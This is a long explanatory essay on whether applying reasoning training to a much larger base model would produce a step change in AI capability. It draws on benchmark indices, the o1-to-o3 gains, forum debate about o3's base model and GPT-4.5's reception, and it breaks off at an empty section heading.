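# Would reasoning training on a much larger base model produce a step change in AI capability?

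## What a base model is, what reasoning training adds, and how a jump is measured

Developers build a large language model in stages. They first train a network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. In early 2025 some forecasters argued that developers had so far applied the problem-solving stage only to fairly modest networks, and that applying it to a much larger one would produce a sharp jump in capability. OpenAI's o3 had already improved greatly on its predecessor o1, apparently without a much larger underlying network. The question is whether the predicted jump came, and how much of it was due to the larger network.

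### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, a network is trained on a very large body of text, code and other data. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting network is the base model. It can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions because it has not yet been trained to do so.

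Researchers score a base model by how well it predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of a model that reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in the test text, then average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

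Pachocki links the first figure to fluent conversation, the second to useful step-by-step reasoning and the third to new results in mathematics, though the steps between them look small. He adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that figures from two developers can't be compared directly, because scores vary with the test data and with how text is split into tokens. Loss also covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

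### Reasoning training and longer thinking

Reasoning training is a form of that reinforcement learning, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model writes many solutions to each problem, including its reasoning, and the program marks the final answers right or wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable, and the process repeats with the updated model. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Habits such as checking an intermediate result become more common because attempts that contain them succeed more often. A reasoning model is one that has been trained this way and writes a long chain of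 thought before answering.

The loop can only reinforce what the model already produces occasionally. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 64 attempts then has a 6% chance of containing a success, so most batches provide no useful signal. A better base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance with the same batch size. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is one way a larger base model could make the same reasoning training more effective. OpenAI's post is consistent with this, since Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as one of several techniques that draw out abilities latent in the pretrained model.

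The gains from reasoning training were large from the start. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the beginning of the year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. They credited reasoning training and judged that the improvement had come largely without larger training runs.

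Part of such a gain comes from how people run the model. Without changing a reasoning model's weights, a user can let it write 50,000 tokens on a problem instead of 5,000, or run several attempts and keep the best. This part of the gain is hard to separate from the effect of training, because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes, heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation at the time of use all arrived within the same few months. According to Pachocki, thinking at length raises capability drastically but does not change the loss.

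### What "larger" means

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A common approximation for pretraining is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens, so pretraining a model that uses 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The words "in use" matter because many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, has 397 billion total parameters, of which 17 billion are active. The number of active parameters determines the arithmetic per token, while the total determines the memory needed, since the chips must hold every weight. To serve a very large model cheaply, a developer needs a large enough scale-up domain, which is a group of chips linked closely enough to run one model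 almost as a single machine. A "much larger base model" may therefore have more total parameters, more active parameters, more training compute or all of these, and developers of closed models seldom disclose any of these figures.

Benchmark performance rises fairly predictably, roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in compute should bring about the same modest improvement as the last. The forecasters who expected a jump claimed that reasoning training would turn this ordinary gain in the base model into an unusually large gain in the finished model.

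Distillation complicates any comparison of models by size. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A small model can gain much of a large model's skill this way. If the developer never releases the large model, outsiders may attribute the small model's skill to a better training method when it actually came from a larger base model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

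A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. It barely distinguishes between early models, which score near zero, or between later ones, which score near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which adapts statistics used in school examinations to place pupils who sat different papers on one scale.

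The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
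| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. According to Epoch AI's overview, the fit connects 41 benchmarks this way. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

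Pairs of related models in Epoch AI's published scores give a sense of how much a point represents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its chat model V3. R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1, so reasoning training and the longer thinking that goes with it added between six and seven points. GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more computation on each question than the standard GPT-5.2, scores less than two points higher. For pretraining, Meta's Llama 3.1 family offers a comparison because Meta trained its three sizes on about the same amount of text. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took roughly nine times the compute and added 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took roughly six times the compute and added 3.5. These gains fit the logarithmic rule only loosely, but the uncertainty intervals are wide, and Meta also used the largest model to improve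 the later training of the smaller ones, which would narrow the gap between their scores.

The ECI is least reliable for the most capable models, where a step change would have to be measured. Once the best models score near 100% on most benchmarks, only the few hardest tests can distinguish them, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model of June 2026, scores 162.5 with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is almost three times as wide as the one for GPT-5.1, partly because GPT-5.1 is next to a fixed anchor. The forum essay *General capability* raises a more basic objection. It compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its steps, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 130 to 140. Epoch AI calls the scale linear but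 concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. It collects tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and works out how long each takes a skilled person. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80% of the time). A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself works. Bengio and colleagues cite a rise in the best horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that when the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

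Long tasks are expensive to build and time, so the suite has few of them, and the estimate for a very strong model depends on a handful of results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a program can mark as pass or fail are tidier than real work, and that OpenAI's data on its own internal use show much shorter horizons, growing more slowly. His objection matters more for what a given horizon is worth in practice than for whether one model stands out from its predecessors on the same tasks, though a jump on tidy tasks could still overstate the jump in useful work.

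### What counts as a step change

A jump in capability is measured against the existing trend. Epoch AI fits a line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, and finds a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Every later model is measured against a rate of 14 to 15 points a year.

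Here, a step change means a model that scores above the trend line through earlier frontier models by clearly more than their usual scatter around it. All 13 models are within about 2.2 points of Epoch's line, and none is more than 1.7 points above it. Epoch also draws a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. The top of that band is 3 to 5 points above the line over the fitted period and more than 6 points above it by the end of 2026, where the line is an extrapolation. A score two points above the line is therefore ordinary, while a score six points above it would have been remarkable in 2025 and somewhat less so in late 2026.

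Later models show whether a break in the trend is a level shift or a slope change. A level shift is a one-time rise, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting increase in the rate. The arrival of reasoning models looks like both. In mid-September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above its line for other models, and it then rose more than twice as fast. Epoch AI found this combination on three of the four measures it examined. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration.

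As an invented example, suppose the line rises 15 points a year and stands at 160 on 1 January, and a new model released that day scores 166. The line gains 1.25 points a month, so it would have reached 166 in late May. The single score establishes only that the model is about five months early. The table shows three ways the example could continue.

| | 1 January | 1 July | Next 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
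| Old trend line | 160 | 167.5 | 175 |
| Best model, if progress falls back to the trend | 166 | 167.5 | 175 |
| Best model, after a level shift | 166 | 173.5 | 181 |
| Best model, after a slope change to 25 points a year | 166 | 178.5 | 191 |

Each score is uncertain by three points either way, so the July model's score might not show which row is correct, and it can take a year of releases to tell. A larger base model, more reinforcement learning and longer thinking could each have produced the six-point gain, so none of the rows shows its cause.

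Pretraining loss can be used to assess the base model alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight segments to OpenAI's published losses. In the fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. This fit assumes one abrupt change in slope. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same simplification to detect accelerations, and warns that real ones may be more gradual.

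## September 2024 to February 2025: two explanations of the gain from o1 to o3

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and presented the much stronger o3 on 20 December. OpenAI staff attributed the improvement to more reasoning training. Some outsiders suspected that o3 also had a larger base model. If they were right, some of the jump predicted from reasoning training on a larger base model had already happened.

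### What OpenAI announced

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. The largest gains came in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. On some writing tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, to GPT-4o. Two graphs show o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to think about each question. Accuracy rises steadily in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute.

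OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream, and Willison (2024) recorded the slides in *Live blog* as they appeared. The table compares his figures with those from September. AIME is an exam for strong American school students, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces is a competitive programming site with chess-style ratings. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples.

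| | GPT-4o | o1, September table | o1, December slides | o3, December slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 1,891 | 2,727 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | – | 25% to 32% | 75.7% to 87.5% |

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that o3 solved 25.2% of the problems on FrontierMath, where the previous best was about 2%. o3 also beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

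The two o1 columns are not directly comparable. The December figures for AIME and GPQA match o1's September scores from a majority vote over 64 attempts, while the September column shows single attempts. If o3's 96.7% came from single attempts, the slide understated its gain. Codeforces ratings have no ceiling, so they measure the two improvements better. The rating rose by 865 points from GPT-4o to o1 and, on the December figures, by 836 points from o1 to o3.

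The ARC-AGI-1 scores also depend heavily on how OpenAI ran and trained the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at a cost of roughly $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at roughly $4,560. Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both settings. OpenAI had also included three quarters of the public training puzzles in o3's training data, and the foundation had not yet tested a version trained without them. Some of the rise from o1's 32% may therefore come from training on the benchmark's puzzles and from repeated attempts, neither of which depends on the size of the base model.

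### What OpenAI's staff said caused the gain

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the clearest explanation in posts that Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024) reproduces. He described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 came from scaling up that reinforcement learning. His colleague Jason Wei stressed the speed, writing that the step from o1 to o3 had taken three months, whereas pretraining had produced a new model every one to two years.

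The three months between the announcements of o1 and o3 are weak evidence that both used the same base model. Davidad, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that OpenAI had held back o1 for safety testing but announced o3 before such testing. Mowshowitz puts the real gap at four to five months. OpenAI could also have pretrained a larger base model for o3 while it was still working on o1.

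OpenAI first quantified the change when it released o3 on 16 April 2025, saying that it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning at the time of use (OpenAI, 2025). "Training compute" could mean all of o3's training or only the reinforcement learning (RL) phase. Epoch AI believes it means only RL, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. If OpenAI had meant all of o3's training, a larger base model would almost certainly have been part of the tenfold increase, since pretraining probably accounted for most of o1's total. The surrounding passage in OpenAI's announcement supports Epoch AI's reading, because it is about repeating the scaling of pretraining "this time in RL".

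OpenAI added that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and latency, so longer thinking can't account for the whole gain. The claim also fits a base model of similar size to o1's somewhat better than a much larger one, because a larger model normally costs more per token. But OpenAI could have offset that cost with shorter answers or more efficient hardware.

All these statements cover what OpenAI increased, not what it held constant, and OpenAI has not named the base model of either o1 or o3. Outsiders guessed at what had changed. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, wrote in ARC Prize's post that no amount of extra compute applied to GPT-4 could have produced o3's result. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, with a second model judging them. Another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes was sure that o3 differed from o1 only in its training data.

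### MiloSal's argument

In February 2025 a contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as MiloSal addressed the question directly in a short note, *What is o3's base model?* The note starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose training method DeepSeek had just published, and reduces that method to three steps:

1. Start with the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base.
2. Fine-tune it on machine-written examples of long, step-by-step problem solving.
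3. Apply reinforcement learning on hard mathematics, coding and similar problems, with rewards for a correct answer and for the right format.

DeepSeek's full procedure also used R1's successful solutions to build a second fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, followed by another round of reinforcement learning, according to the study notes *Reasoning Models*. DeepSeek trained a variant, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without any worked examples. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1. A fairly ordinary base model could evidently reach about o1's level on that exam through reasoning training alone.

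MiloSal inferred that OpenAI had made o1 from GPT-4o in much the same way. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* similarly calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1, and attributes o1's gain to the new training method, not to much more training compute.

MiloSal called it a "convenient explanation" for o3 that OpenAI had repeated the o1 process on a better base model, something like GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, neither of which was public at the time. MiloSal gave two reasons to doubt this. First, o3-mini, the small version of o3, had the same knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing) as GPT-4o and o1, in late 2023. Second, MiloSal would have expected o3 to perform better if it had been built on GPT-5.

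The second reason is weak on its own because it assumes that a larger base makes a reasoning model much better, which is the point in dispute. Someone who expected only the usual modest return to scale could find the same o3 scores consistent with a larger base.

MiloSal's best guess was that o3 started from "4o+", meaning GPT-4o fine-tuned on some of o1's outputs. The next round of reinforcement learning would then start from a stronger model of the same size. MiloSal also supposed that o1 had been something of an experiment, and that o3 had received a better training setup and the full compute budget. If so, OpenAI had obtained the whole improvement from a model of GPT-4o's size, and the effect of a larger base was still to come. MiloSal concluded that "once the reasoning paradigm is plugged into GPT-5, we'll have big problems."

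### The replies on compute and convergence

Vladimir Nesov, who often writes on LessWrong about training compute, objected to the note's use of "GPT-5". Each new whole number in the GPT series had meant roughly 100 times more pretraining compute. If the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a GPT-5 in that sense would need about 2 × 10²⁷. Nesov estimated that the largest system then available to OpenAI, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, could supply about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. OpenAI couldn't train a GPT-5 until it had a data centre in Abilene, Texas, with about seven times the power, so he expected the model in 2026 if OpenAI kept to its naming convention.

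By these estimates, o3's base might have been trained with up to about 15 times the compute of GPT-4, but not 100 times. The estimates also weaken MiloSal's second reason, because showing that o3 falls short of a GPT-5 base does not rule out a base in between.

Another exchange concerned whether DeepSeek had run its reinforcement learning until it stopped helping. MiloSal quoted DeepSeek's statement that it trained R1 "until it achieves convergence on reasoning tasks". If reasoning training stops improving the model at around o1's level, extra training cannot explain o3, and a better base model becomes the natural explanation. If it keeps helping beyond that level, OpenAI could have reached o3 through more training alone.

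Nesov replied with R1-Zero's published training curve. DeepSeek had drawn it with the number of training steps on an ordinary linear axis, where it seems to flatten. He read off the accuracy each time the number of steps doubled:

| Training steps | Accuracy at first attempt | Gain since previous row | Gain per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.45 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
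| 8,000 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last column explains the apparent flattening. Each additional thousand steps brought a smaller gain than the one before, but the gain per doubling did not shrink. OpenAI's graph for o1 has a similar shape on its logarithmic axis. Nesov concluded that longer training might explain some of the change from o1 to o3, and thought new automatic graders, which would have let OpenAI train on more kinds of problem, were probably a large part of it too.

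The curve is good evidence that DeepSeek had not exhausted the method by 8,000 steps. It is weaker evidence about o3, because it describes one model on one exam, and accuracy can't rise by 0.10 with every doubling for long. Two more doublings would take it close to 0.9. Nesov also noted that DeepSeek's remark about convergence referred to R1, while the published curve was for R1-Zero. Still, his reply removes one reason for thinking that o3 must have had a new base.

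### What the knowledge cutoffs show

Nesov also doubted that o3-mini's cutoff was much evidence about the full o3. He thought o1-mini might have its own small base, pretrained on a specialised mix of data, so the mini models could have a separate history from the full ones. A different commenter suggested that OpenAI might have distilled o3 into an older small model such as GPT-4o mini, which would give o3-mini an old cutoff regardless of the full o3's. The commenter added that if the full o3 had a cutoff later than 2023, that would be convincing evidence that GPT-4o was not its base.

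The full o3 did have a later cutoff. OpenAI's model documentation lists 1 June 2024 for o3, and October 2023 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. The DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* gives the same June date for o3-pro, which OpenAI describes as a version of o3 designed to think longer. By the commenter's reasoning, GPT-4o was not the base of o3.

However, the terms were too strict. A developer can continue pretraining an existing model on newer text, which moves the cutoff without changing the network's size. In its January 2025 release notes, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that moved its training cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. A refreshed GPT-4o could therefore have had the same cutoff that OpenAI lists for o3.

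A cutoff also doesn't reveal a model's size. OpenAI's documentation lists a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4o, and June 2024 for GPT-4.1, a later chat model that OpenAI priced below GPT-4o. So o3-mini's late-2023 cutoff was compatible with a larger base, and o3's mid-2024 cutoff is compatible with a base no larger than GPT-4o's. Cutoffs can rule out an unmodified copy of a particular model as the base, but they can't settle MiloSal's question.

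It is also unclear which o3 the test applies to. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had shown in December 2024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released model accepts images, has less compute for each question, and was tuned further for chat and other products. OpenAI also said it had not trained the released model directly on the ARC puzzles.

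ARC Prize measured 41% for the released o3 at its low setting and 53% at medium, against 76% and 88% for the December version's two settings. The released o3 still scored well above o1, which had reached 25% at low and 31% at medium, so a substantial gain remains without the extreme spending of December or direct practice on the puzzles. But the June 2024 cutoff is for the released o3, while the scores that prompted MiloSal's note came from the December version, which never had a published cutoff.

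The public evidence weakly favours a base of about GPT-4o's size for the December o3. McAleese, a member of OpenAI's staff, said that o3 used more reinforcement learning than o1, and R1-Zero's curve shows that such training could still deliver large gains. The main evidence for a larger base is the size of the improvement, but more reasoning training, new training problems and longer thinking could together explain that too.

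### What would follow from each explanation

If o3 had a much larger base model than o1, pretraining would explain part of the gain, and reasoning training would be less powerful than o3's scores suggested. Larger bases would matter a great deal, but OpenAI would already have taken one of the available steps up in size. Later progress would depend on how quickly developers could build still larger models, which requires new data centres.

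If o3 had roughly the same base as o1, reasoning training was as powerful as it looked, and developers had not yet used the gain from a larger base. But that gain could be small. To reach his conclusion, MiloSal must also assume that a larger base and reasoning training reinforce each other, or that a larger base greatly improves capability by itself. The way OpenAI built o3 doesn't establish either assumption.

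The premise is easier to examine with four scores than with one. The top row of the table below is close to the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. The other two rows are invented.

| | Without reasoning training | With the same reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller base | 133 | 140 |
| Larger base, if the two gains simply add | 140 | 147 |
| Larger base, if the two gains reinforce each other | 140 | 153 |

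Reasoning training adds seven points in the middle row, just as it does for the smaller base, and 13 in the bottom row. Someone who saw only the finished models, at 140 and 153, could tell that the new one was far better, but not whether pretraining had improved more than expected or the same reasoning training had become more effective.

### Three routes to a jump

Even if the two gains simply add, a jump is possible, because a developer that finally trained and released a much larger model would deliver the accumulated pretraining gains all at once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) noted that early in 2025 the public had not yet seen any models much larger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The Llama 3.1 comparisons from the previous section imply between 4.5 and 10.5 ECI points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so Nesov's factor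 of 15 would be worth roughly 5 to 12 points, or four to ten months of progress at the usual rate.

A delayed gain of this kind would be a level shift. It would look abrupt when plotted against time but ordinary against pretraining compute. It would also show up before reasoning training. The larger model's loss would be about what earlier scaling trends predicted, and its plain chat version would beat the previous chat model by about as much as its reasoning version beat the previous reasoning model.

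MiloSal's warning better fits a different route, in which a larger base gains more from the same reasoning training because it produces more successful attempts to reinforce. A researcher could test this by training two bases of different sizes from the same family on the same problems, with the same number of training steps and the same limit on answer length. If the larger model starts higher but improves by the same amount per doubling of training steps, the gains from size and training add. If it improves more per doubling, they reinforce each other.

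The problems in such an experiment would have to be hard for both models. Otherwise the larger model would reach the maximum score of 100%, and the test would understate its gain. If the larger model showed a steeper curve, and the curve stayed steeper as developers increased reasoning training, each further increase would add more capability than it would in the smaller model. That could change the rate of progress lastingly.

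A jump can also come from crossing a threshold. If a task requires 100 steps in a row and one error ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. This seemingly minor improvement at each step would greatly raise scores on a benchmark made of such tasks. People who use the model for long pieces of work would notice it too, because they could leave whole tasks to it.

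Mike Bober-Irizar, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that language models do much worse on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as the grids get larger, though people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. He argued that o3 was the first model able to handle grids of the usual size reliably. Mowshowitz took this to mean that much of o3's gain on the benchmark might come from its ability to handle the whole grid, which would make it a smaller general advance than the score suggested.

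Sorting results by task length would help identify a threshold. If there were one, scores would rise sharply on tasks just beyond the earlier model's reach and change much less on others, while accuracy on single steps would improve smoothly. This pattern would not show that a larger base model caused the gain. If o3 used GPT-4o's base or a similar one, then OpenAI got o3 past the threshold on ARC-AGI-1 with only reasoning training and longer thinking.

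These routes can also operate together, so the most useful evidence would be all four scores from the table for one family of models, with the same thinking time for each question. OpenAI's public models came close to providing three of them. GPT-4o was the smaller model without reasoning training, and o1 was probably built on it. GPT-4.5, released at the end of February 2025, was a much larger chat model without reasoning training. The missing score was for a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5.

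## February to September 2025: why GPT-4.5 was not turned into a reasoning model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 without reasoning training, and by the end of September it had not announced a reasoning model built on it. GPT-5, released in August, probably had a smaller base. Reasoning training had looked like the obvious next step for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's reasons for skipping it matter for the forecast. If hardware or timing prevented it, the predicted jump could still come later. If OpenAI judged that a reasoning model of that size would not be worth its cost, the forecasters had probably expected too much from a larger base.

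### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest and attributes its improvement to more compute and data in pretraining, along with changes to the architecture. OpenAI disclosed neither its parameter count nor its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 6 to 27 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

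OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini at its high setting. SimpleQA tests models on short factual questions, and SWE-Lancer tests them on paid freelance programming jobs.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

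GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gains in factual knowledge and school mathematics. It was still far behind o3-mini, a much cheaper model, on mathematics and bug fixing. Pretraining may not explain the whole gain over GPT-4o, because OpenAI also used new post-training methods, some of which relied on data from smaller models.

A reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would also have been hard to assess on the usual tests. On AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 27 points more than GPT-4o, and o1 scored 65 points more than GPT-4o. If the two gains simply added, the combined model would score 102%, so it could have reached the maximum whether or not a larger base makes reasoning training more effective. METR's time horizon left more room to measure further gains. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) put the model's horizon at around 30 minutes, between GPT-4o's and o1's, though METR had tested an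 earlier version, using software optimised for o1.

OpenAI expected pretraining and reasoning to "complement each other", and wrote that models like GPT-4.5 would be "an even stronger foundation for reasoning and tool-using agents". This is a weaker claim than MiloSal's forecast, because it would be true even if a larger base added only its usual few points to the finished model.

The price made the combination look difficult. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, listed what OpenAI charged on launch day per million tokens:

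| | Input | Output | Cost of a 50,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | $0.50 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 | $3.00 |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | $7.50 |

GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. Price is a poor guide to a model's size, since OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o and still charged six times as much per token for it. But a reasoning model writes many thousands of tokens before it answers, so a high price per token adds far more to the cost of each answer than it does for a chat model.

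When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might stop offering the model to developers because it was so expensive. About six weeks later, it announced that it would do so. Its documentation page, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, recommends o3 or GPT-4.1 instead, which both cost $2 per million input tokens.

### Disappointment, and the case that GPT-4.5 was on trend

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn (2025) that the company had originally intended GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, to be GPT-5 (*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*). They said OpenAI chose the more modest name because Orion never showed a large improvement across the board. According to *GPT 5*, a running collection of reports on the model, The Wall Street Journal had reported in December 2024 that Orion was officially the GPT-5 project and had already taken at least two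 large training runs.

OpenAI's system card originally stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Kahn reports that OpenAI deleted the "frontier" remark within hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, called the release "a nothing burger". Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is an outsider's belief, but it fits the public coding scores.

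Other users thought the benchmarks missed the improvement. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* collected many of their reactions, which praised the model's writing, humour and breadth of knowledge. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, felt everything was about 20% better, much as when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63% of professional queries, and the podcaster Nathan Labenz recalled that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. The economist Tyler Cowen expected the model to be "amazing" once OpenAI combined it with reasoning.

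The blogger tmychow's post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares GPT-4.5 with the scaling trend of Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its methods probably changed little in that time, so differences in the models' benchmark scores should mostly reflect pretraining compute. The post fits a curve to those scores and extends it to GPT-4.5, assuming that OpenAI trained it with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the curve.

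On this view, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they compared it with OpenAI's more recent models instead of with GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models. Better data and post-training had let some models match or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size. Users already had two years of improvements when GPT-4.5 arrived, so they noticed only what the larger base model added to those improvements.

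The extrapolation supports the claim that pretraining still worked, but only roughly. A commenter on the post noted that post-training had become more effective and more focused on popular benchmarks, so only the unreleased base models could isolate the effect of pretraining. An analysis by Epoch AI suggests a weaker result. It used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers had not disclosed it. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times GPT-4's. If the real figure was ten times GPT-4's or more, GPT-4.5 scored like a model with about a third of its compute or less. But in Epoch AI's checks, such estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by a factor of five, so they can't establish that GPT-4.5 fell short.

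### Epoch AI's explanation

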